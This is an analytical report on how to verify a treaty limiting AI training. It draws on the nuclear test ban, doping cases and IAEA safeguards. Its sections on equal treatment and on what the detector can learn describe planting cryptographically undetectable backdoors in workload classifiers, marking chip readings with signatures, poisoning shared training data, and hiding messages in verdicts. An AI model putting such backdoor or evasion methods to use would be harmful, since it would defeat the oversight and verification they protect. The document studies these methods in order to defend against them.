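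Seismologists outside government could examine the event because data from several of the stations that recorded it were openly available. They placed it beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Its S waves were strong compared with its P waves, as they usually are in an earthquake, and a smaller event followed in the same area about four hours later, as an aftershock would. In early November the Central Intelligence Agency, after consulting a panel of outside experts, concluded that the event had not been a nuclear test.

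Open recordings protected Russia, the accused state, in this case. It did not have to admit foreigners to its test site to prove anything, and its accusers corrected themselves in under three months. Much of the evidence was the event's location, which can be determined without a screening formula. Specialists could also weigh the comparison of P and S waves alongside everything else they knew, although Working Group B later judged that kind of evidence too risky for an automatic rule.

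### The allegation about Lop Nor

A more serious dispute began on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. His speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), contains no recordings, magnitudes or calculations. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

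In a statement published the same day by CTBTO (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, said that the network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, told reporters that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Floyd had not gone that far, and a network that reliably detects only explosions above 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller one.

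Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that on 17 February a second US official, Christopher Yeaw, described a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nor test site in western China. He called it "a singular explosion" and said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake. He had also looked at other data that he did not publish.

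The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the treaty's own network, so the recording was part of the shared data. In another statement that day, also published by CTBTO (2026), Floyd confirmed two very small events at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart, and gave rough positions for both. Floyd said that they were far below 500 tonnes and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two positions are about 59 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although location estimates for such small events can be badly wrong.

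The published screening rule could not be applied to these events, because a magnitude of 2.75 is below its cut-off of mb 3.5 and neither event reached the centre's reviewed bulletin. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found only one event in that bulletin for the region between 21 and 23 June. It occurred more than an hour later, and he considered its magnitude of 3.87 too large for anyone to mistake it for the alleged test.

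Kitov, who helped write Coyne and colleagues' account of the data centre, then searched the network's recordings for smaller events. His program compared them with the waveforms of 76 known events in the region, a method that can find signals about ten times weaker than ordinary processing can. It found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic results, and Kitov does not identify any of the 30 as the alleged test. They show how much activity the official bulletin misses in this region, where he estimates it is complete only above about magnitude 4.

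NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, came closest to an independent assessment of the disputed signal. Liang reports that NORSAR found a small signal at 9:18 with P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, which can point to an explosion. It warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from a single good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

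Decoupling makes the American account physically possible. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found a cavity in salt had reduced an explosion's apparent yield by at most 70-fold, and that a cavity in hard rock would likely reduce it 20- to 40-fold. Past Chinese tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock. At that reduction, a 300-ton explosion there would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons, well below what the network is sure to detect. Kitov adds that hot gas from such an explosion may seep through cracks to the surface, where radioactive traces would reveal the test even if the seismic signal did not.

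### What the treaty would allow if it were in force

Under Article IV, a state that suspected a test could demand an explanation, which the suspected state would have to provide within 48 hours. It could also request an on-site inspection based on the network's data, its own technical evidence or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection within 96 hours. The team would arrive no more than six days after the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The two positions in Floyd's statement are too far apart to fall within one such area.

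To get an inspection, the accuser would need the votes of 30 governments on the Council, so it could rely on secret analysis alone only if they were willing to trust it. The Council could penalise a frivolous or abusive request by making the accuser pay the costs or suspending its right to ask for inspections.

The United States and China cannot use the treaty's inspection process because the treaty is not in force. According to CTBTO, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it by February 2026. It enters into force only after 44 named states have all ratified, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023) and the United States. Deccan Chronicle notes that China and the United States, as signatories, have a duty under international law to uphold the ban in the meantime. There is not yet a Council to vote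 on an inspection, and after six years the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors would look for have decayed.

### What an accusation from unpublished analysis can achieve

When DiNanno gave only a date, Floyd responded with a general denial. After Yeaw named a time, a magnitude and a station, both the treaty's organisation and NORSAR could say that a signal existed. Yeaw did not reveal how American analysts tell explosions from earthquakes. An accuser can therefore keep its criterion secret and still have others check part of its case, provided that it says where to look and the others hold the same recordings.

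The shared data could not get governments to agree on what the signal meant. The Polish research institute PISM (2026) considers it impossible to rule out a misreading while the American intelligence remains secret. Its analysts say the signal could have an innocent explanation, such as a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment without a nuclear chain reaction. They also see the lack of any challenge from members of Congress with access to the intelligence as a sign that the agencies were confident. That is reasonable evidence that the agencies were sincere, but it gives other governments little evidence of whether the analysis is right.

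Governments that cannot check the analysis have to judge the accuser instead, and in this case the United States had an interest in making the accusation. DiNanno raised the allegation while explaining President Trump's instruction to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", and he used it to argue for a new arms control arrangement. China called it a pretext for American tests, and supporters of either government could hold their position without examining the seismic data.

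The accusation may also have helped China. If China did test in June 2020, it now knows that the Americans noticed a magnitude 2.75 signal at a distance of 720 kilometres. It also knows that they have dated only one of the several tests they allege. Similarly, an inspected state learns about a secret workload classifier from the classifier's verdicts.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. The Energy Department plans to use the data to refine its algorithms. This suggests that the algorithms for decoupled explosions had room for improvement when officials made the claim about 2020, but it does not undermine that claim.

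Outsiders had recordings of both the Kara Sea and Lop Nor events, so openness alone does not explain why the first dispute ended and the second has not. The 1997 Kara Sea event was stronger and more stations recorded it, so independent specialists could reach a common answer. The Lop Nor event had a magnitude below 3 and only one station recorded it well, so the recordings can be interpreted in more than one way, and sharing them does not resolve the ambiguity.

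### Private classifiers on shared readings

An AI treaty with this design would give both states the same authenticated readings from agreed sensors. A published workload classifier would clear work that plainly resembles permitted use. Each state could then run its own secret classifier on all the readings, including those the published one had cleared, and could change it every month without the other state's agreement.

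The Lop Nor dispute illustrates why a secret classifier would be a poor basis for a finding of violation. It would be more useful for choosing what to examine next. If the operator had to keep records of its computation, fixed by hashes as in Cankaya's proposal, a state whose private classifier flagged certain chips on a certain afternoon could request those records and have the computation repeated without explaining its suspicion. These records would not decay the way radioactive gas does. If the state also requested many records at random, the operator could not easily tell which requests came from the classifier, and would therefore learn much less than China could have learned from Yeaw.

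Two features of the test ban would be hard to reproduce in an AI treaty. Recordings of ground motion contain few secrets, so states can share them with everyone, whereas detailed power and network readings could expose how a company builds its models. The parties to an AI treaty might therefore share those readings only with each other, and then no counterpart of NORSAR could offer a third opinion. A treaty between two states would also have no 51-member council to decide whether a suspicion justified an inspection. The negotiators would have to agree in advance how many records each side may demand, and a state would use up part of that allowance each time it acted on its own private judgement.

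## What an inspected state needs to check before it accepts a detector

A state that lets a rival's detector into its data centres will want to check that permitted work rarely sets off an alarm, that the detector treats both states alike, and that it collects nothing beyond what the treaty allows. These checks differ in how much of the classifier the state has to see. It can measure false alarms by testing a sealed detector on its own permitted work, and it can check collection largely by watching which readings go in and what comes out. Equal treatment is harder to check, because even the complete program may not show whether it favours the state that built it.

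### False alarms and the pressure to explain them

Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent for their classifier on honest non-training work. They scored their headline accuracy on 30-second stretches of readings, and the false-alarm rate appears to be for the same stretches rather than for whole runs. If so, a chip that serves customers all day would produce 2,880 stretches and about 88 false alarms.

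The false alarm rate for whole runs depends on how inspectors combine the results from each stretch of a run. A rule that flagged a run only when at least half its stretches looked like training would clear nearly every honest run if the errors were random, but if they were concentrated in a few kinds of work, it would flag those kinds every time. Concentrated errors seem more likely, because in Kimpson's test one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers flagged every stretch of prompt reading as training.

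Most alarms under a treaty would also be false if forbidden training were rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97 per cent of alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs they collected were training. If one run in 1,000 were forbidden training, the classifier would almost certainly flag it, along with about 31 honest runs, so about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

An inspected state would want to measure the false-alarm rate on its own work, because Rahman and Tajdari did not test services that answer many users at once, data-processing pipelines or predictive analytics. It could run these workloads past the sealed detector and count the alarms without seeing the features or the threshold. But it takes many runs to show that a rate is low. If n honest runs produce no alarm, the state can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Even a perfect score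 on Rahman and Tajdari's 537 non-training runs would show only that the rate was below about one in 180. If only the total number of alarms were announced, the tests would give the state's engineers less help in building a surrogate for the detector.

Once the detector is in use, a state that knows it is innocent will ask what set off each alarm. The inspectors could say that the chips' power use rose and fell too regularly, but the state's engineers would then know to break up that pattern in a forbidden run. A few dozen such answers could reveal much of what the classifier looks for. If the inspectors refuse to explain, they can ask for the records of the flagged run, but then the innocent state has to expose its own work. One side or the other therefore has to reveal a secret to settle a disputed alarm, unless both agree to leave it unresolved.

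### The Veerpalu case

Sports arbitrators have heard a case in which the accused challenged the threshold itself. In January 2011 the Estonian cross-country skier Andrus Veerpalu gave a blood sample. A laboratory tested it for manufactured growth hormone by comparing the amounts of different forms of the hormone. The ratios were above limits that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had published in June 2010. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he appealed.

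In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport placed the burden of proof on the federation for every part of the test, including the limits. The arbitrators accepted the test as reliable but did not accept the limits, and they lifted the ban in March 2013.

WADA wanted no more than one false alarm in 10,000 clean samples, a standard about 300 times stricter than Rahman and Tajdari's rate. It had calculated the limits from the blood of 45 men for one test kit and 48 for the other. A group that small has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a value so extreme that it occurs only once in 10,000 samples, so WADA had to fit a curve to the values it had and extrapolate. It used one type of curve for the first study and another for two larger follow-up studies, because the original type no longer fitted. The arbitrators thought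 the original type would have given significantly higher limits in the follow-ups.

The federation's side first described the wrong curve and corrected its account only when the arbitrators sent a second set of written questions. The arbitrators also could not establish which samples WADA had left out and why, so they found it impossible to "reverse engineer" the limits. They did not conclude that the limits were wrong. According to doping.nl's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, a summary of the award, they saw many signs that Veerpalu had taken the hormone.

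Veerpalu could read the limits, but neither he nor the arbitrators could check how WADA had arrived at them. An accuser with a secret threshold would have a weaker case before the same arbitrators. The award does not require a calculation to be public, although the lack of evidence of peer review counted against WADA's. The arbitrators might have accepted a well-documented calculation shown to them in confidence. Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove facts about a program without revealing it.

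A treaty could also appoint a more deferential judge. The ski federation's own doping panel had upheld the case against Veerpalu after deciding that it was in no position to review a method WADA had approved. States could agree to treat a detector's results the same way, but a government facing penalties would have far more reason than a skier to reject a judge who would not examine the evidence.

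The ski news site FasterSkier reported that the ruling in effect made it impossible to prosecute anyone else on the same limits. Similarly, if a state discredited a treaty's threshold in one dispute, every other verdict that relied on it would be open to challenge. The inspecting state would do well to document its calibration runs, its exclusions and its reasons before making an accusation. But anyone with all those documents could calculate the threshold, so a penalty can rest on a hidden threshold only if someone other than the accused checks them.

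### Equal treatment and hidden backdoors

A detector can be unfair by accident if, for example, it is fitted to Nvidia chips and raises more false alarms on Chinese ones. WADA had a similar problem because the athletes of African origin in its first study tended to have higher hormone ratios than the Caucasian athletes. It calculated a limit for each group and applied the higher one to everyone. This protected clean athletes in both groups but probably let more cheats through in one of them. Negotiators could base the threshold on whichever chips produce the most false alarms, and each state could check that threshold on its own machines.

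Deliberate bias is harder to find. The state that builds a shared classifier could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the verdict when the readings carry a secret mark. It could then hide its own training runs by giving them the mark. Rahman and Tajdari mention a backdoored classifier only as an absolute worst case, in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and swaps the program, but a state that wrote the program could add a backdoor without infiltrating the regulator.

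If each state builds its own classifier to judge the other, a backdoor that exempts the builder is useless, and the danger becomes false accusation. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both abuses with a tax authority that buys a model to choose which returns to audit. The company that made the model hides two lists in it, so that it never flags favoured people and usually flags disfavoured ones.

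Testing cannot rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious builder can add one to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original versions differ. The method uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of the key can produce but any program can check. The altered classifier checks the fine detail of its input for a valid signature and changes its output if it finds one.

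Chip readings can carry such a mark. Software reports memory use in megabytes, and a program can adjust that figure more or less at will. With one reading per second and eight bits in each, 64 seconds of readings would hold a 512-bit signature, a common length.

This kind of backdoor is mainly a danger in a secret classifier, because anyone who read the program would notice code that checks signatures. But the 2022 paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden even after publication, in two simple kinds of neural network. The builder follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible computation can tell the altered network from one trained without tampering, even with all its weights and training data. An inspected state could therefore examine such a detector in full and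 still not know whether its rival held a key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this result to a class of deeper networks and hide the backdoor even from a searcher with unlimited computing power. They also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gave its maker no real advantage, because someone without the key could do at least as well.

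None of the full-access results covers a random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's. The nearest is in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which studies a defender who has the full program and must decide whether a particular input is the one that activates a backdoor. For a single decision tree of moderate size, the defender can do this as quickly as the tree can classify the input. For programs in general, no efficient defence exists, again under cryptographic assumptions. The result for trees assumes that every possible input is equally likely and that the activating input is random, but chip readings are far from uniform and a cheating state would choose its own activating input. The detector also has 400 trees rather than one.

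A state could also plant a backdoor by contributing mislabelled runs to a shared training collection. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method cannot hide the backdoor's rule as securely as a cipher hides a message. Any procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples can also be used to learn it from labelled examples, so a defender with full access and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can rebuild the rule. However, the other state would first have to know which runs carried the mark, and the proof does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers.

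Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues does this by querying the suspect model at many random points and combining the outputs. The method needs the true relation between inputs and correct outputs to be simple, for example close to a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown this for chip readings, and logistic regression, a linear method, scored poorly on them, which suggests that a linear formula would not fit.

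Controlling how the classifier is built gives the surest protection. The 2022 paper suggests checking the training itself and having several parties generate the random numbers together. This would take little computing for a random forest. The two states could agree on the labelled runs and the fitting method, and each could contribute random numbers without seeing the other's first. Each would then fit the forest on its own computers, and the results should match exactly. They would also need to repeat some of each other's labelled runs to check the labels.

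If the two states built the random forest classifier together, neither would have to search it for a backdoor, but both governments would know how it works and could use that knowledge to evade it. Publishing a classifier that one state had built alone would reveal the same information without establishing whether the classifier was fair.

### What else the detector can learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether a rival is complying can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, applies their argument to limits on AI computing.

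The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI data centres between these two cases, because they are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who measures chip use there could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

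Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings do not include a model's weights or data, which partly answers this concern. But they also cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on the chip. If a treaty added more sensitive sensors to catch better disguises, those sensors would probably collect more of this kind of information.

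Daley warns that even a series of summary reports can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can reanalyse stored data with better tools. Inspectors could use an archive of raw readings to investigate matters unrelated to the treaty. This risk is smaller if the operator keeps the readings and hands over only hashes, as in Cankaya's design.

A secret criterion also creates a risk that the classifier's verdicts will carry hidden messages. For example, the classifier could flag a few stretches of permitted activity whenever it recognised a particular military workload. The inspected state would be unlikely to notice a few deliberate false alarms among 88 accidental ones per chip per day. Reporting only a single monthly total for each data centre would greatly limit the information that could be hidden this way.

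Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the monitoring channel has collected, kept and passed on. The state can do this without knowing the threshold, but it would need to see the program that computes the features or tightly control its output. Whether filtering would work against a hostile state is, in his words, "conjecture". He also expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

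### A trigger for inspections or proof of a violation

There is much less pressure to disclose the criterion if an alarm only prompts further investigation, as in Daley's imagined treaty. There, a joint secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) when the evidence suggests a violation.

| Demand | What the inspected state needs if an alarm is proof | What it needs if an alarm only triggers an inspection |
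|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The calibration data and the calculation of the threshold, open at least to a tribunal | A cap on the number of inspections |
| Equal treatment | A jointly built classifier | A jointly built classifier, or one private classifier per state |
| Limited collection | Control over the readings kept as evidence | Control over the readings and over what inspectors see during a visit |

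If the number of inspections per year is fixed, the inspected state no longer needs to know how accurate the detector is, because a poor detector wastes the inspecting state's own allowance. If only 3 per cent of alarms were correct, inspectors would use up about 32 inspections for each real violation, so they would have to raise the threshold or look for other evidence first. Some inspections should also go to runs chosen at random, so that runs the detector has passed can still be examined. In the tax example, the people on the secret list escape because nobody examines a return that the model has passed.

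An independent inspection under an AI treaty can also repeat the recorded computation, which would provide evidence separate from the detector's result. The ski federation had no such evidence against Veerpalu. It tried to use his earlier test results and an alleged admission, but the arbitrators excluded the results for lack of documentation and found no admission, so the ban depended entirely on the test's decision limits.

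But the trigger moves part of the disclosure from the inspecting state to the inspected one, because every false alarm can expose a permitted workload to a rival. The two governments would have to negotiate how many such visits to allow. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Some governments have objected even to the confidential plans that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to choose its inspections.

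Inspections also take time. Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. And the inspected state may refuse the visit. The accuser would then have only the alarm as evidence, and other governments would ask how the detector had produced it. To avoid that, the treaty would have to make refusal itself a violation.

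## Confidential inspection plans at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. Since 2001 it has written individual inspection plans for a growing number of states, and it does not give those states the plans. Each state agrees in advance which inspection methods the Agency may use, but does not see how the Agency has ranked the ways the state might cheat. Russia and other governments have disputed the practice since 2012, though only some of their objections concern secrecy.

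### The uniform criteria

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the Agency's safeguards, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Each state signs an agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with what they count and measure on site.

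By the early 1990s the Agency was planning inspections with a checklist called the Safeguards Criteria. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew 2020) describes a checklist of 13 chapters, each for a different kind of site, that the Agency applied in the same way in every country.

The criteria were based on numbers that a state could know. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The Agency's public glossary puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the goal is one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months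 for spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. A detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit, determines how thorough the checks must be.

A state that knows all these numbers still does not know which items the inspectors will pick. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and the state empties four of them to obtain one significant quantity. Inspectors who choose containers at random must open 44 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50 per cent chance and 6 for a 20 per cent chance. The state can do the same calculation, but because the choice is random, no four containers are safer to empty than any others. It could instead take 80 grams from every container, and the inspectors would then need measurements precise enough to reveal a 4 per cent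 shortfall. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency is to use random sampling, so even the uniform system had a small, replaceable secret, the selection of items, of the kind that Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

The timing of visits was easier to guess. The criteria fixed how often inspectors had to check each type of material, so a state could expect them at roughly regular intervals and anticipate much of what they would do. In the 2014 report, the Director General criticizes the criteria on slightly different grounds, calling them mechanistic because they listed activities without giving the purpose of each one, and inspectors concentrated on completing the list.

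The system's worst failure came from gaps in what inspections covered and had little to do with predictability. Inspectors looked mainly at material and sites that states had declared. Their checklist did not cover what Iraq was hiding, so Iraq did not need to find ways around the checks. In 1991, working under a United Nations Security Council resolution, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods and separating small amounts of plutonium. By one estimate that Mayhew cites, Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993.

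In response, the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the Agency then finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

### From possible paths to a plan

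Under its newer practice, the state-level concept, the Agency considers a state's whole nuclear industry rather than one site at a time. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) describes how the staff write the plan for each state, called a state-level approach. They start from three objectives that apply to every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

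The staff then analyse every technically plausible path by which the state could acquire material for a weapon. The IAEA's 2014 report gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the resulting plutonium in another secret facility. The analysis does not consider whether the state wants a bomb.

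Each step on a path gives the Agency a technical objective, so this example produces four:

- detect the missing uranium
- detect the manufacture of targets
- detect the misuse of the reactor
- detect the extraction of plutonium

The staff rank the objectives by the state's technical abilities, how close the material is to weapons use, how many paths an objective covers, and how well the Agency can address it. Where possible, they list more than one way to meet each objective. To look for secret plutonium extraction, for example, inspectors could take environmental samples at research institutes, and analysts at headquarters could study information about the state's research.

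Six factors about the state also shape the plan:

- its type of agreement and the Agency's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- which inspection methods are practicable there
- how well it cooperates
- the Agency's past experience of working there

An annual implementation plan then turns the approach into a schedule, which the Agency can vary more for some states than for others. Under the 2013 design, states without an Additional Protocol could expect inspectors to pursue every objective on every path, with about the same effort at declared sites each year. For states with the broader conclusion, the Agency pursues only selected objectives on selected paths each year. The Agency therefore has the widest range of confidential choices in the states it has the most reason to trust.

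### What the state is told

The IAEA's 2014 report describes the state-level approach and the annual plan as internal documents. The Agency discusses "relevant parts" of the approach with the state. Mayhew explains that these talks concern measures in the field, such as whether the Agency can install remote monitoring.

| Information | What the inspected state gets | What other member states get |
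|---|---|---|
| Measures the Agency may use | The full list, in its own agreement and protocol | The model agreement and protocol |
| Method for writing plans | The 2013 and 2014 reports | The same reports |
| Ranking of paths and objectives | Discussion of the parts the Agency considers relevant | Nothing, because the document is internal |
| Activities chosen for the year | Talks on practical arrangements, but not the plan | Nothing, because the document is internal |
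| Results | Statements on the inspections and the conclusions from them | A yearly conclusion for each state |

When it carries out its confidential plan, the Agency may use only the measures in the state's agreement and protocol, within agreed limits on routine inspection. INFCIRC/153 also requires it to keep the number and intensity of inspections to the minimum that is effective. An equivalent AI treaty would fix the sensors, the permitted audits and their maximum number, but the inspecting side would keep secret which ways of disguising a workload worried it most.

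The Director General defends tailored plans and random inspections, but he does not argue in either report that a state could cheat more easily if it saw its plan. The 2014 report's section on information security concerns the sensitive information the Agency holds. A plan ranks the routes by which a particular country could acquire material for a bomb, so there is also a clear reason to withhold it from everyone else.

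The reports were restricted to member states, but Arms Control Law, a law blog critical of the agency, published both. According to its post *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a friend sent the blog's author the second one.

### The dispute from 2012 to 2014

The Agency had used the term "state-level concept" in its reports since 2004 without serious opposition. In a 2010 speech, Herman Nackaerts, the head of its safeguards department, described existing practice as "very much prescriptive and criteria driven" and called for a new approach. Mayhew thinks the speech gave governments the mistaken impression that the concept itself was new. The department's wording may have added to their unease. The department set out to make safeguards "more focused on areas of concern" in the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear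 Verification 2012–2013*, which raises the question of who decides what is a concern.

At the Board's June 2012 meeting, several governments complained that they could not tell what the concept was or where the Agency was applying it. Later that year, Russia's delegation accused the Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, of making decisions "behind closed doors". The General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked for a report, but the one the Director General issued in 2013 made the dispute worse. Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer who defends the concept, calls the reaction "decidedly vitriolic" and complains that some governments used the occasion to attack reforms from the early 1990s.

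Critics feared that political judgements would influence the Agency's conclusions. Some suspected that the Agency would use the concept to exercise the Additional Protocol's powers in states that had not adopted it. Others thought that the Secretariat had consulted only some governments. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) welcomed the number of states that had objected to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution.

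The Secretariat then invited written questions, received 18 responses and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. In the much longer report that followed, it answered that Agency staff would follow the same procedures for every state with the same type of agreement, that internal committees would review the plans, and that neither the Agency nor any state would acquire new rights or obligations. The General Conference included that last assurance in its 2014 safeguards resolution. Mayhew reports that even some of the loudest critics received the report well.

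The settlement did not persuade everyone. Arms Control Law stated that its view had basically not changed. In October 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, who represented Russia on the Board, objected that the Agency expected states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the Agency could turn into a supranational body for analysing intelligence.

### Russia's position in 2025 and 2026

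The Agency went ahead, and by 2016 it had rewritten the 53 existing approaches. In 2017 it wrote 62 more, the most in any year up to 2020. By the end of 2019 it had approaches for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

Russia still considers the matter open. At a 2025 preparatory meeting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, Russia's representative, Mikhail Kondratenkov, said his government was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the concept (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Russia wanted the report to set out the procedures and each side's rights and duties, and to go to the Board for approval. At the 2026 conference, Kondratenkov said the approaches were "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states until the Board had considered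 such a report and decided on it (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

The two sides disagree about whether the Board has to make a decision. The Board took note of the 2013 report, which, according to Mayhew, members usually understand as approval. He also thinks a technical change in how the Agency carries out its existing powers does not need the Board's approval. According to the 2014 report, the Board has delegated the implementation of safeguards agreements to the Director General. Russia wants an explicit decision on a full set of rules. The plans have limited effect on Russia itself, because it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the Agency inspects only facilities that it selects from those Russia offers.

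### Secrecy, unequal treatment and intelligence

The dispute mixed three complaints that call for different remedies, and the secrecy of the plans seems to have mattered least. Mayhew identifies the main points of conflict in 2012 as the danger of political conclusions, unclear terms, and the Board's part in developing the concept, and does not list a demand by states to read their own plans. Russia's complaint about closed doors concerned how the Secretariat had adopted the method, so publishing the plans would not have resolved it.

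Tailored inspection plans raised concerns about unequal treatment. Under the old criteria, two reactors of the same type received the same inspections in every country. Tailored plans deliberately treat similar sites differently, and the Agency can promise only to follow the same procedure when deciding how each is inspected. Some governments argued that judging a state by its national system of accounting for nuclear material would disadvantage developing countries. One state feared losing the lighter inspection regime it was about to qualify for.

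The cooperation factor drew similar complaints, because staff could use it to reward friends and punish opponents. The Secretariat responded by breaking it down into things an outsider could check, such as whether the state files reports on time, lets inspectors in, answers their questions and issues their visas. Publishing this list does little harm, because a state has to cooperate to score well, and cooperating does not make a secret programme harder to find. A safeguards specialist quoted by Mayhew says that poor cooperation changes neither the paths in a state's analysis nor the priority of the objectives.

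Secrecy makes suspicions of bias harder to settle, because a state that thinks its neighbour is inspected less strictly cannot compare the two inspection plans. Under a treaty with only two members, each would at least know how often the other had inspected it and by what means.

The third complaint concerned the use of intelligence from other governments. Russia raised it soon after the Board's 2011 finding that Syria had breached its obligations, which relied largely on information from the United States and seemed to justify the concern. The Secretariat replied that such material is a very small part of what it uses, and that it always checks the material and raises it with the state concerned before doing anything else. It admitted that some had proved not to be credible. Mayhew adds that, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Agency quickly identified American evidence as "not authentic".

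The Agency also cannot act on an allegation unless it names a place that inspectors can visit. Intelligence may therefore direct an inspection without serving as proof, much like the alarms of a private workload classifier. Kondratenkov went further in 2026, demanding that the Agency rely only on information whose credibility the Secretariat is ready to defend in open debate. Governments that supply intelligence would probably stop under such a rule to protect their own methods.

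### Whether the new plans detect more

Defenders of confidential inspection plans argue that tailored plans let the Agency spend its time where a state could most easily cheat, rather than repeat the same checks everywhere. They also argue that random and unannounced visits make it harder for a state to hide material before inspectors arrive. By 2014 the Agency could make unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states and was using short-notice schemes at 46 facilities in 13 states.

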